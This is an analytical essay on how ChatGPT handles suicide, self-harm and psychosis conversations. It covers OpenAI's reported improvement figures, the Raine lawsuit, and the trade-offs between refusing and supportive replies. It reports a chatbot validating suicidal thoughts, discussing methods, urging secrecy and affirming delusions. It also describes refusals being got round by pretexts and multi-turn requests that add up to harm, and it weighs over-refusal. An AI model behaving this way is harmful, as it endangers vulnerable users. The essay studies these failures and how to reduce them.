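OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies about self-harm and suicide, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point the user to professional care or other people. Some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies, and some rated replies from different models.

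OpenAI reported that undesired replies fell by 65–80%. The table shows where that range comes from, along with two other sets of results.

| | Self-harm and suicide | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, against August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Desired replies in automated tests, August version | 77% | 27% | 50% |
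| Desired replies in automated tests, October version | 91% | 92% | 97% |

The first row shows an estimate, based on recent ChatGPT traffic, of how often replies did not fully match the guides. OpenAI gave only the relative change. A fall of 65% could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, and the difference would matter greatly to users. For self-harm, the estimate also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time, such as expanding access to crisis hotlines and sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, so training can't account for the whole fall.

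The clinicians' review is a useful but slightly different check, because it compared the new model with GPT-4o. They reviewed just over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Two people choosing yes or no at random would agree half the time. The clinicians' disagreement limits how precisely anyone can score replies to a person in crisis.

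The gains on automated tests were largest in the two areas where OpenAI had built new tests around its existing models' failures. On the addendum's older tests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 19.5% to 11.0% for requests for self-harm instructions and from 12.6% to 6.7% for users' intent to harm themselves. Language models graded these tests against OpenAI's policies.

At the end of November 2025, researchers at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave dangerous advice to people with mental illness, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025), which drew on The Guardian's coverage. An incident summary in OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) reports that the model affirmed delusions, a fault the update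 was supposed to reduce. If the researchers tested the updated model, its high score on OpenAI's own delusion tests overstated how well it handles delusions.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. GPT-4o, the model he used, predates safe-completion training, so the case is about earlier written guidance on how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users.

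The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI made this possible by no longer requiring refusals. According to the complaint, the company's 2022 rules required an outright refusal when a user asked about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, it says, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". It says OpenAI then took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025. The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

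TIME quotes guidelines from July 2022 that told the model to "provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'", and guidelines from May 2024 that told it not to quit the conversation. According to Futurism, the 2024 document also told the model to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources where applicable, so it described something close to a guiding answer.

The complaint's claims about OpenAI's motive and the effect of the new wording are still unproven. The replies it describes would have broken the 2024 rules too, which told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. If the account is accurate, the model failed to follow its guidance, and the court may have to decide whether the guidance made that failure likely. The complaint calls the instructions contradictory because they required the model to keep discussing self-harm without reinforcing it. Crisis counsellors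 do this routinely, but they have training, colleagues and the option of calling for help.

The timing of Adam's growing use is weak evidence by itself. A new edition of a public document doesn't show that the deployed model changed on the same day, and a person whose distress is getting worse may write more because of it.

In public, OpenAI has mostly asked people to wait for the evidence. On the day of the original lawsuit, it published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve and said its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI calls the lawsuits complex, says the initial filings often leave out many circumstances, and promises to make its case respectfully. Neither statement addresses the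 claim that OpenAI gave up refusal for the sake of engagement.

No trial has begun. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine case with eleven others and paused them all until a judge was assigned. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and Adam's father opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of these procedural steps decides whether the allegations are true. On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*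 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares those suits with the states' recently settled claims against Meta.

### How acceptable answers add up

The complaint describes a relationship that developed over thousands of chats, but the reward formulas in safe-completion training and Oyster-I score one answer at a time. A series of answers can be dangerous even if each one would pass on its own.

One reason is that information accumulates. Let $D_t$ be how far the first $t$ replies together help someone towards harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, with $D_0 = 0$. A grader that judges only the newest reply sees the increase, $D_t - D_{t-1}$. Suppose it accepts any increase below 0.1. Ten replies that each add 0.09 all pass, but

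$$D_{10} = \sum_{t=1}^{10} (D_t - D_{t-1}) = 10 \times 0.09 = 0.9$$

The person asking about fireworks could get there without any trick by asking for an overview, then for an explanation of one part, and then asking whether their own plan has a mistake.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also points out that a request that looks ordinary alone may look very different after earlier signs of distress. A grader that reads the whole conversation can catch this. But if training rewards each reply separately, the model has already earned full credit for the earlier reply that invited the dangerous request. An offer to continue may even raise that reply's helpfulness score, because the risk it creates appears only in the next turn. A reward for retention, like Oyster-I's, would also encourage such offers.

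Then there is plain repetition. If each reply has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 replies is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Real failures aren't independent, since a model that has gone along with a harmful idea once may be more likely to do so again. Even so, the calculation shows why a good score on single replies is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who talks to it every night.

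OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations selected as likely to cause failures. It didn't say whether this was the share of replies or of whole conversations. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would contain no unsafe replies.

By May 2026 the company was training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. Safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. For risks that spread over separate conversations, a model now writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. With these, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again left out the starting rates. The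 summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a mistaken summary could still make the model needlessly cautious with someone. Users saw no meaningful difference in everyday chats, although few of those would involve a summary.

Other companies' models have the same problem to very different degrees. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) ran 420 multi-step attacks on AI systems. The share that elicited harmful content ranged from under 2% to about two thirds, depending on the system.

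### Plain refusal and its limits

The case for a plain refusal is stronger for suicide and self-harm than for other subjects. A refusal gives the user nothing that could add up to harm over several turns, and the model can repeat it unchanged throughout a long conversation. Refusals are also easy to audit. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a model had refused far more often than OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable. The tasks differ, but a parent, regulator or court can check a rule against discussing methods much more easily than a rule about being supportive. Adam Raine's parents are suing for a stricter rule, under which ChatGPT would automatically end any conversation in which a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

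However, refusals are predictable only if users can't easily get round them. In an earlier test of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, conducted for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), the chatbot refused some harmful prompts. PBS reports that researchers easily got round these refusals by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend, which a teenager could also do.

The main objection is that a refusal leaves a person in crisis with nothing. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users it reported four months later, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. The man in Tang and colleagues' study who came to value being told to seek help would not have got that advice from "I can't answer that". Kireyev found that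 refusals often make people less likely to send another message, but someone in crisis who stops writing may have turned to a friend or may have given up. Neither the CCDH nor OpenAI followed real users to find out which replies led them to get help.

Ending conversations automatically would also end many harmless ones, because signs of suicidal thoughts or intent are so rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain them, explicitly or implicitly. If a detector caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 20 harmless messages for every one it caught. A detector that flagged only discussion of methods might do better, but it would still cut off nurses, novelists and worried parents, as well as people who had just told the chatbot something they had told nobody else.

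Developers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating what information the model gives from how it responds to the person. The model can refuse every request for methods, including fictional and educational versions, and still respond to the distress and give a crisis line. OpenAI's "soft refusal" of 2024 worked roughly like this. An auditor can check whether the reply contains any method information, which is a yes-or-no question, and leave the harder judgments about tone to clinicians. This approach turns away some novelists and teachers. The replies can also become a template that ignores what the user wrote, as happened with the fine-tuned PsychoSafe model.
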